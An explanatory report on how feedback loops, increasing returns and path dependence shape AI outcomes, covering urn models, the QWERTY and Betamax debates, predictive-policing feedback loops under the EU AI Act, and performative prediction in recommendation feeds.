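# Governing slow structural dynamics in AI: feedback loops, early advantages and path dependence

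## How small early differences become large ones, and why AI rules find this hard

Some effects of artificial intelligence (AI) build up through repetition, unlike those that come from a single event, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. A recommendation system learns from clicks on the items it displays. A company with many users collects more data than its rivals, uses the data to improve its product and so gains more users. When a government writes rules around the technology of the time, firms spend money to comply, and any later change to the rules makes them spend more.

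In processes of this kind, a small difference at the start can produce a large one at the end, and a remedy that would have been easy early on may be difficult or useless later. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1980s, using examples such as typewriters and car engines, and have argued ever since about how much harm these processes do. Both the theory and the disagreement matter for AI because most rules apply to one product at a time.

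### Four terms

A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes part of its later input. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound, which the amplifier makes louder again, until the loudspeaker howls. This is a reinforcing loop, which enlarges differences. A thermostat forms a balancing loop, which shrinks differences by running the boiler less as the room gets warmer.

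Increasing returns occur when each adoption or sale makes the next one more likely or more valuable. For example, a messaging app is nearly useless to its first user but becomes hard to do without once their whole family uses it.

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on present conditions. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone uses it. Which side wins may depend on a dog running into the road in the first week, and nobody could deduce it from the drivers' preferences, since they had none.

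Lock-in is a state in which leaving a path is so difficult or expensive that few or none do, even if another path would have been better. For example, a homeowner who prefers another country's wall sockets would have to change every plug in the house, and would then have trouble finding new lamps that fit.

People often treat the four as the same thing, but they can occur separately. The thermostat is a feedback loop without path dependence, because the room ends at the same temperature whatever happened that morning. Increasing returns do not guarantee path dependence either. In *Path Dependence* (2006), Scott Page of the University of Michigan describes two rivals that both gain from their own successes, but one gains so much faster that it wins in every possible history. Path dependence can also arise without increasing returns, for instance when a budget or a piece of land has room for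 only one project and an earlier one has taken it.

### The Pólya urn

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcing loop is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Each ball drawn at random goes back in with another of the same colour, and the draws continue without end. The chance of drawing red equals red's share of the balls, so every red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

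Suppose the urn holds *n* balls, of which *r* are red. With probability *r/n* the next draw is red and red's share becomes (*r*+1)/(*n*+1). Otherwise it becomes *r*/(*n*+1). The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

$$\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{r+1}{n+1}+\frac{n-r}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{n+1}=\frac{r}{n}.$$

The expected share after the next draw therefore equals the present share. The same is true for every later draw, so the expected final share also equals the present share. The share in any single urn can still change a good deal. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. The share settles because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills up.

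Adding one red ball before the first draw gives red two of the three balls and raises its expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. Red then ends with the majority in three runs out of four. If the extra ball is added when the urn already holds 50 of each colour, the expected share rises only to 51/101, a gain of about half a percentage point. Raising it to 2/3 at that stage takes 50 extra red balls instead of one, even though the rule for drawing has not changed. Chance also moves the share much less from then on, and about 95 percent of runs that reach 50 of each colour finish with red between 40 and 60 percent.

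The urn has limits as a model. On average, it preserves a proportional lead but does not enlarge it, so a lead of two to one stays two to one, although the gap grows from one ball to a thousand by the time the urn holds three thousand. The urn is also not path dependent in the strict sense, because the result depends on which draws occurred and not on their order. Page points out that three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and that both sequences have the same probability (1 in 20). Page also describes a balancing version, in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Every run of that urn tends to half and half, so an extra ball at the start gives no lasting advantage.

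In many real processes, the leader's chance of making the next gain is probably larger than its current share. Suppose we draw three balls from an urn, putting each back before the next draw, and then add a ball of the majority colour. If two thirds of the balls are red, the chance that the new ball is red is 20/27, or 74 percent, so red's lead tends to grow. A fixed point is a share at which the chance of adding red equals red's current share, and it is stable if the process returns to it after a small push. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987) proved in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* that shares in a wide class of such urns converge to stable fixed points, with early random fluctuations selecting which one. The three-ball urn has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, but 1/2 is unstable, so the urn ends up almost entirely one colour.

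A partial remedy therefore works differently in the two urns. If somebody adds enough blue balls to raise blue's share from 20 to 40 percent, the gain lasts, on average, in Pólya's original urn. In the three-ball urn it tends to shrink, because at 40 percent the chance that the next ball added is blue is only about 35 percent. A remedy there has to raise the trailing colour above 50 percent or continue indefinitely.

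### Arthur's buyers and David's typists

Arthur's model of adoption, which he published in its final form as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), uses buyers instead of balls. Technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Half of the buyers are R types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S types, who naturally prefer B. Each must buy when their old machine wears out, so nobody can wait to see which technology wins. Every adoption improves that technology for the next buyer. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which the buyers will arrive.

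Suppose each type's natural preference is worth 3.5 points and each earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. An S buyer still takes B while A leads by three users or fewer. Once A leads by four, its extra users outweigh the preference and the S buyer takes A too. Every later buyer also takes A, so its lead keeps growing and B never sells again. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that S buyers switch once A's lead exceeds their natural preference divided by the value of one earlier adopter.

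Before lock-in, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. With these numbers, the lead reaches four in one direction or the other after sixteen purchases on average. A starts with an even chance of taking the whole market, but one free user raises that chance to 5/8, and two raise it to 3/4. Unlike in the urn, the order of events matters here. If four R buyers arrive before four S buyers, A makes all eight sales, but if the same buyers alternate, each product makes four.

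Arthur concluded that standard policy tools lose their effect after lock-in. A small subsidy for B does nothing, because every sale widens the gap it would have to close. A small intervention at the outset may decide which technology wins, but the government then has to choose when it knows least about either (the EU AI Act has its own history of debate over acting early or late). If the benefits of experience run out, however, both technologies can share the market. Arthur left open whether any real part of the economy works this way.

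The typewriter keyboard made the idea famous. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced the layout to the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes, who rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals soon appeared that did not jam and had more sensible layouts. One of these, the "Ideal" keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

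David's explanation begins with touch typing, which was introduced late in the 1880s and designed for the Remington layout. A machine was more useful to an office if typists knew its layout, and typists had more reason to learn a layout that offices already used. The cost of using a layout therefore fell as it became more common. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists' training was hard to undo, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. David noted that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining on the rival Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. He concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "standardization on the *wrong* system".

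### How common is harmful lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis contested almost every step of this argument. Their paper *The Fable of the Keys* re-examined the typing experiments and the early competition among keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The official tests are at least awkward for David. The Library of Congress (2023) recounts that the Navy reported a rise in output of about 74 percent after training, but that the US government ran its own trial in 1956 and within months decided to stay with QWERTY. Because the government bought its own machines and employed its own typists, it had much less of a coordination problem than a scattered market of offices and typing schools, and would have had strong reason to switch if the gain had been anywhere near 74 percent.

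Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time that it would. In the third, an inferior outcome arises or persists even though people knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it. They argue that only the third kind amounts to a market failure, and that writers on the subject tend to treat the plausibility of the other two as support for it.

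Liebowitz and Margolis test the claim on a numerical example of Arthur's. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff climbs faster and overtakes A's after about thirty adoptions. In Arthur's account, everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if buyers can see all the payoffs, and each buyer's payoff depends on the final number of users, it is in their interest to start with B. If nobody can see the payoffs, choosing A was not an avoidable error. An avoidable error requires somebody to know that B is better and fail to profit from it, and an owner usually can profit. They picture A and B as two towns where firms gain from having neighbours. With a hundred firms expected, the landowner in A could afford to spend up to 1,450 on attracting the first arrivals, and the landowner in B up to 2,090, so the better site should win.

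Their historical test is the video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which always allowed a longer recording at the same picture quality, and it was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977. On this account, the early leader lost to a product that buyers liked better. Experimental evidence also supports them. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), from the history blog Jane Takes On History, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked in 2009 for laboratory markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none.

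The replies concede some of this. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, insists that path dependence is a property of random processes that cannot escape the effects of their history, and that it can occur with or without market failure. The distinction is sound, but it is hard to square with the word "wrong" in his 1985 paper. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) observes that the studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis still put Dvorak ahead, by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. It also finds that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem of 1873. An advantage of a few percent may well be too small to justify retraining, in which case there is lock-in but no great loss.

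Cases where the state was an early customer may be better examples. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors, then widely considered inferior, became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them for submarines. By the time a civilian market existed, light water had a long head start. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) confine their negative finding to private markets and say less is known about other settings. Their remedy, an owner who pays early users to take the better path, has no obvious counterpart in a police force, a court or a treaty.

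American health insurance developed without any owner who stood to gain from steering it towards a better outcome. In Page's summary of work by the political scientist Jacob Hacker, wage controls during the Second World War stopped firms from raising pay but not from offering benefits. Employers short of workers offered health cover, unions and employees came to expect it, and a health-care system grew up that catered to firms rather than individuals.

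Any AI case raises the question of whether a loop really carries early differences forward, and the separate question of whether the outcome is worse than one that people could actually have reached. Evidence for the first is much easier to find. The market remedy, in which a technology's owner subsidises early users, may well get the better technology adopted, but the owner will still own it when everyone depends on it. The remedy therefore addresses the risk of choosing the wrong standard, but not the risk of one company controlling the right one.

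### Structural risk

The matching idea in discussions of AI risk is structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and relations among many actors rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced this perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts were sorting nearly all AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system badly, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914, which worked as intended. On one prominent but disputed account, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the First World War.

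They test for a structural problem by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved better. In many situations, the level of risk would hardly have changed. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than which event set it off.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

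A typical safety rule names a type of product, puts duties on the company that sells it and describes a harm to avoid. This works well when the harm can be traced to a particular product and company, but it can miss harm that builds up over many steps. In a Pólya urn, each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same color. An inspector could find every draw fair, and the urn may still end up nine tenths red. Testing an AI system before release can miss the same kind of problem because the system's outputs have not yet come back as inputs, as they can when a system allocates police patrols. Responsibility may also be spread across many parties. If a thousand firms each choose the leading supplier for sensible reasons, no single firm has caused the resulting concentration, and a duty on any one of them would barely change it. The harm may also be a difference that would seem trivial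 in any single year.

Product rules still have a purpose because they give companies instructions to follow and courts a standard to check, which the structural perspective alone does not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit that the questions this perspective raises are hard to answer, because the effects of technological change are hard to predict. In their account, collective rules require agreement on how to define the problem and where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. Domestic regulators mostly lack the staff and expertise for this work. There is no authority above countries, so a state that fears falling behind may accept risks it would rather avoid.

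### Three European laws and nine cases

Much of the law affecting these processes comes from the European Union. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and policing, and requires disclosure for some others. It also sets separate requirements for general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for models that carry "systemic risk", which in this Act means risk from the most capable models on a scale that affects the EU as a whole. The Act is the closest of the three laws to product safety regulation.

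The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, governs online intermediaries, from hosting companies to social networks. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must regularly assess and reduce "systemic risks". In this law, the term means harms from the design or use of the service, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, fundamental rights and the protection of minors.

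The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, deals with market power. The European Commission designates certain large platform companies as gatekeepers, which must then follow a fixed list of duties, including giving rivals access to some kinds of data. The Commission does not first have to prove that a particular practice caused harm.

Regulators, courts and international bodies have encountered slow processes of this sort in at least nine cases, which fall into three groups. In three cases, a deployed system's outputs feed back into its data: patrol allocation, recommendation feeds, and AI-generated text that ends up in the training sets of later models. Four concern leads among firms and states: Google's search data, the cost of leaving a dominant chip supplier, export controls on chips, and the position of countries that start with little computing power. The last two concern paths in capability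 development and regulation: AI systems that speed up research on their successors, and the thresholds and review dates meant to help the EU AI Act keep up with those systems.

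## Predictive policing and the EU AI Act's clause on feedback loops

Predictive policing means using past records to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit it. In the place-based form, software divides a city into small squares, estimates the risk in each for the coming day or shift and marks the riskiest for extra patrols. Police records reflect how an area is policed as well as how much crime it has, so a forecast that moves patrols also changes the records used for the next forecast. The EU AI Act has a clause on this kind of feedback loop, but the clause probably does not cover the place-based software that made the problem known.

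### Two districts with equal crime

Police records include incidents that residents report and incidents that officers discover on patrol. The discovered incidents drive the feedback loop, because police send patrols to areas with many records, the patrols record what they find there, and the new records train the next forecast. Officers discover nothing on streets they don't patrol, so a forecast that was too low there goes uncorrected.

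Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 recorded incidents in A and 40 in B. The force has 100 patrol shifts a week, and every second shift in either district records one incident. If shifts follow the records, A gets 60 shifts and adds 30 incidents, while B gets 40 and adds 20. The force may instead treat A as a hotspot and send 80 shifts there every week.

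| Records in A and B | Shifts in proportion to records | 80 shifts to the district with more records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 (A: 60%) | 60 and 40 (A: 60%) |
| After week 1 | 90 and 60 (60%) | 100 and 50 (67%) |
| After week 2 | 120 and 80 (60%) | 140 and 60 (70%) |
| After week 3 | 150 and 100 (60%) | 180 and 70 (72%) |

Under the proportional rule, the original error stays proportionally the same, but the accumulating data make it look better founded. Under the hotspot rule, A's share climbs towards 80 percent, a figure set by the patrol schedule rather than by crime.

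Reports from residents can correct the records. If residents of each district also report 25 incidents a week, A's share under the proportional rule falls to 57.5 percent after one week and eventually to 50. But if residents of A report 35 and residents of B only 15, perhaps because fewer people in B trust the police, A's share rises to 70 percent although crime is still equal in the two districts.

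### Simulating the loop

The best-known study of the loop, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), is about drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

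Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. In the notation of Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, the predicted rate in area *r* at time *t* is

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

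Here *μ* is the area's background rate. Each earlier incident, at time *t<sub>i</sub>*, adds a risk that fades at rate *ω*, and *θ* is the size of this aftershock effect. The formula contains no information about race, but any recorded incident raises the forecast, including one that an officer found only because of the previous forecast.

On the 2011 data, the algorithm would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, despite roughly equal drug use. The forecasts did not yet affect the crime records. To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac raised the number of crimes observed in targeted squares by 20 percent and fed the extra records back into the algorithm. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other squares then grew beyond its baseline.

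The 20 percent was an assumption, so the simulation indicates the direction of the effect but not its speed. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, noted that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force, and the company did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the loop does not depend on the drug-use estimates, because even representative records become unrepresentative once targeted patrols add to them. This is a good defense of the loop result, but the two-to-one racial gap still depends on drug crime records that PredPol's customers were not using.

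Ensign and colleagues gave a proof using a version of the Pólya urn in which the balls are recorded incidents. An officer visits one of two areas with a probability equal to that area's share of the balls, and adds a ball for that area if they find a crime. If crime rates are equal, the long-run share is random and depends on the initial records. If they are unequal, the area with more crime ends up with all the patrols, even if officers find crime on 11 percent of visits there and 10 percent in the other area. At an even split, the chance that the next recorded incident comes from the 11 percent area is 11/21, or 52.4 percent. This chance also exceeds the area's current share at every later split, so the share tends to keep rising.

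The proof describes the limit, which may take very long to reach. If old records never expire, the busier area's records must grow about 30 billion-fold, on the average path, before its share rises from 50 to 90 percent. Real systems discard old data, which speeds up this shift, as do wider gaps in crime between areas. In a simulation with two Oakland areas, where records expired at 1 percent a day, the urn eventually sent every patrol to the area with more crime, although its true share of crime was 56.7 percent.

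Adding resident reports, weighted equally with discoveries, greatly reduces the error. For the same two areas, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives a long-run share of about 60 percent, which is three percentage points too high. This assumes residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding a larger share of discovered incidents in areas that police visit more often. If 90 percent of patrols go to A and 10 percent to B, the police drop 90 percent of the incidents discovered in A and 10 percent of those discovered in B. If the two areas have equal crime, 90 of every 100 discoveries come from A and 10 from B, and the filter keeps nine from each. With the filter, both the urn model and a simulated PredPol settled around the true crime rates. The filter works on the inputs, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's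 code. However, the force would have to label each incident as reported or discovered, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the fix may fail where discovery rates do not track true crime.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) ran simulations on invented data for *Bias in algorithms* (2022). The first had two districts with equal crime and started with 20 percent of patrols in one and 80 percent in the other. A simple proportional model kept that split, but naive Bayes, a standard machine-learning classifier, sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks. When patrols started evenly split, naive Bayes amplified random noise until it sent them all to one district. This took between 75 and more than 400 weeks, and each district got all the patrols in five of the ten runs.

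FRA's second simulation applied the earthquake model to 25 neighbourhoods with equal crime, five of which had historical rates 50 percent above the rest. After a simulated year, predicted crime had risen in those five and fallen elsewhere. Even with accurate historical data, the model eventually overestimated crime in the areas that started highest. FRA concluded that cleaning the historical data does little on its own, while limiting extreme predictions had some success. It stressed that in real police forces, people interpret forecasts before sending patrols, and they may interrupt the loop or trust the software too much.

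Returning to human methods may not end the feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's method with conventional hotspot maps on Baltimore crime data, over 300 simulated days and eight settings. PredPol's method was the most accurate on average in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five. Both methods produced feedback, and predictive policing amplified bias faster overall, although the racial gap in police share drifted fastest under a hotspot map based on one month of data in five settings. In some simulations, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias in Oakland does not apply to every city.

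### What the Los Angeles trial can show

The main field evidence comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from PredPol's method or from a police analyst, and officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on PredPol days with arrests on analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

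The racial mix of arrests hardly differed between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, police arrested 1,887 Black people on analyst days and 1,818 on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, total arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, from 102 to 208 in Southwest. Reported crime also roughly doubled, so arrests per reported crime stayed about the same, except in the Foothill division, where they fell. Black people made up 70 percent of arrests inside Southwest's boxes on analyst days and 76 percent on algorithm days, but with numbers this small, chance could easily explain the difference.

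The trial is good evidence that replacing an analyst with this algorithm did not quickly change whom the police arrested. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether arrests under both methods were biased. It also reveals little about a slow feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division and added to the same crime records. Any distortion from the algorithm's patrols could therefore affect later maps from either method. To isolate the loop, researchers would need to assign each district to a single method for years and compare how the districts' records diverge.

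The software also forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues argue that any loop would then send police back to places where residents ask for help. This is a serious objection to applying the Oakland result to burglary patrols, and it fits Ensign and colleagues' finding that reports weaken the loop. The argument is less reassuring where reporting rates differ widely between districts. Brantingham and colleagues also think pessimism may be justified if forecasts use arrests or discretionary offences.

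### What Article 15(4) covers

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or minimize the risk of biased outputs "influencing input for future operations", and address any remaining loop with "appropriate mitigation measures". The wording describes the policing loop accurately and does not require proof that anyone has been harmed.

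The duty falls mainly on a system's provider because it concerns how the system is built. But the police force decides how closely patrols follow the forecast and whether officers label discovered incidents as such, and a vendor cannot apply Ensign and colleagues' filter without those labels. The problem is smaller if the force writes its own software, because Article 3 then makes the force a provider as well as a user.

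It is less clear whether the clause covers a system that its supplier retrains in batches, say every six months. On a narrow reading, such a system does not learn after release, because it stays fixed until the supplier replaces it with a new version. On a broader reading, it keeps learning, because data from its use shape each version. FRA took the broader view in 2022, counting batch models among those that continue to learn after deployment. This reading fits the purpose of the clause better, since the loop is the same whether the data return every minute or twice a year. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties.

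A feedback loop can also run in a system that does not learn in the ordinary sense. If a supplier permanently fixed *μ*, *θ* and *ω* in PredPol's formula, new incidents would still raise the next day's forecast. The loop arises because records feed back into the system, but the clause applies only if the system learns. Article 10 partly fills this gap because it applies whether or not the system keeps learning. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026), a student thesis, also finds a gap in the Act for emergent bias, which arises only when a system is in use.

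The bigger obstacle to applying Article 15(4) to place-based forecasts is the term "high-risk". Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems that assess this risk using other information as well. Someone who scores highly may attract more police attention, which can lead to more arrests and a higher score. Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 people drew on arrest data and could have created such a loop. A similar European system would fall under Article 15(4) if it used more than profiling and kept learning.

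A crime forecast for a street corner does not assess any particular person. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) treat place-based forecasts as outside the ban in principle, and the law-enforcement part of Annex III does not mention places. That part does refer to the past criminal behaviour of "natural persons or groups", but it seems strained to read "groups" as covering a neighbourhood's residents, since the software counts incidents at a location and burglars often live elsewhere. FRA pointed out in 2022 that the draft clause did not apply to place-based systems, and the final Act left them out too.

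The Act's clause on feedback loops therefore probably excludes the systems that most research on these loops has studied. One can defend this exclusion, because a score attached to a named person can affect that person more directly than an extra patrol car. Discrimination law also still applies to forecasts about places, and one that burdens a minority neighbourhood without good justification may amount to indirect discrimination. However, FRA notes that indirect discrimination is harder for victims to prove. A court would also consider the disparity only after it had developed, whereas Article 15(4) requires developers to try to prevent it.

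### Monitoring and measuring a loop

A slow feedback loop may not appear in tests before release, so later monitoring is important. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime to check that they still comply with the Act. The provider may get this data from the organisation that uses the system, but Recital 155 excludes police forces' "sensitive operational data", which Article 3 defines as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Weekly totals of patrols and incidents should usually fall outside that definition, but a cautious force could withhold the detailed logs that would link an incident to the forecast that led an officer there.

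The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended version calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The Act also has no agreed measure of a feedback loop. Article 15(2) only directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards on bias and robustness to support the Act. An earlier international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), describes measures of bias that compare outcomes or error rates between groups. Such measures describe a system at a single point in time, so the same 60 percent share could come from a harmless system or from one in the third week of a runaway feedback loop.

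Measuring a feedback loop requires at least two rounds of data. Semsar and colleagues calculated racial and neighbourhood gaps for every simulated day and fitted trend lines to show how fast each gap was changing. A real police force would also have to separate feedback from actual changes in crime. It could send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places and compare what they find with the forecast. This would give an estimate of crime that the forecast had not influenced, although it would take some officers away from busier streets. FRA recommends assessing such algorithms before deployment and regularly afterwards.

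### Approving changes in advance

US medical regulation has a more developed procedure for systems that change after release. A 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test each update, and assess the benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

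Medical AI can have feedback loops too. If doctors act on a sepsis alarm and prevent the illness, their records may show that patients with those warning signs stayed well, and a model retrained on the records may learn to ignore the signs. A change plan can require the manufacturer to account for treatment before retraining and to test each version on data that earlier alarms did not affect. The manufacturer should compare each version with a fixed baseline, because if it compares each one only with the last, it could pass every test while performance slips a little each time.

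Article 43(4) of the AI Act contains a similar provision. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" and need no new assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, whereas providers of high-risk policing systems generally assess their own compliance. Self-assessment is a weakness when a feedback loop is slow, because the provider chooses both the permitted changes and the tests that might reveal the drift.

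### Where Europe and Britain stand in 2026

The ban on predictions based solely on profiling has applied in the EU since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. A year after the ban began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported no known announcements of enforcement action under Article 5. The July 2026 amendment did not change Article 15's wording on feedback loops, but nobody has to comply with that article until December 2027. Place-based systems have long been used in Europe. In 2022 FRA described Precobs, a burglary forecaster in use in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the Dutch police's CAS, which rates risk across the whole country in squares of 125 by 125 metres.

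British police forces are outside the AI Act, and the United Kingdom has no equivalent law. Forces must follow data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased, and the same reasoning could apply to crime forecasts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials of the earthquake model in Los Angeles and Kent. Kent Police stopped using PredPol in 2018, but the approach has spread. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 British forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had used predictions about individuals. That August, the government launched a programme to build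 a real-time map by 2030 that would forecast where crime is likely to occur across England and Wales.

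## Recommendation feeds and the Digital Services Act

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that software picks and orders for each user. The software estimates how likely the user is to click on, finish or share each item and puts the most promising ones first. Engineers then retrain the software on records of what users do. People click partly on what they like and partly on whatever is at the top, so the records reflect the software's earlier choices as well as users' tastes. An item the feed never shows gets no clicks, even if users would have liked it.

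The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their feeds cause harm. In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of mishandling the feedback loop in its feed. There is good evidence that a feed can change what people see and do within weeks. There is much less evidence about how it affects them over years, and the Act's yearly assessments may not provide it.

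### Predictions that change their own data

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions leave the data alone. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption and called a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let *D*(*θ*) stand for the data that people produce while a model with settings *θ* is in use. Retraining chooses each new model to fit the data that people produced under the last one:

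$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where *ℓ* is the model's error on one observation *Z*. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model again. It is performatively optimal if no other model would make a smaller error on the data that it brings about itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to a video feed. Suppose a user would finish 60 percent of football videos if the feed had no influence. Each percentage point by which the feed's forecast exceeds 50 percent adds a quarter of a point to the true rate, because the feed displays football more prominently. The first model forecasts 60 percent, and the user finishes 62.5 percent. The retrained model forecasts 62.5 percent, and the user finishes 63.1 percent. With further retraining, the forecast and the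 true rate converge at 63.3 percent.

At that point the model would pass any test of accuracy, although the feed has caused 3.3 of the 63.3 points. Even so, another model would be better for the company's forecasts. If the feed forecast 70 percent, the user would finish 65 percent. The forecast would be five points too high, but the user would also have become more predictable, and the average squared error would fall slightly, from 0.232 to 0.230. The user may well have been happier finishing 60 percent, without the feed's influence.

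This loop has no path dependence. Even a feed that starts with a forecast of 90 percent moves to 70, then 65, and ends at the same 63.3. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the data respond only weakly to the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle. History matters in the long run only if there are several stable points, and search rankings seem to come close to having them.

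### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a company can move its users by changing its algorithm:

$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

Here *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what that user would do under a different algorithm *f*, and *F* is the set of algorithms the company could choose. Performative power is the largest average change that any algorithm in *F* would cause. In the football example, a forecast of 100 percent would raise the completion rate from 63.3 to 72.5 percent. If the feed can choose any forecast between 50 and 100 percent, its performative power over that rate is therefore 9.2 percentage points.

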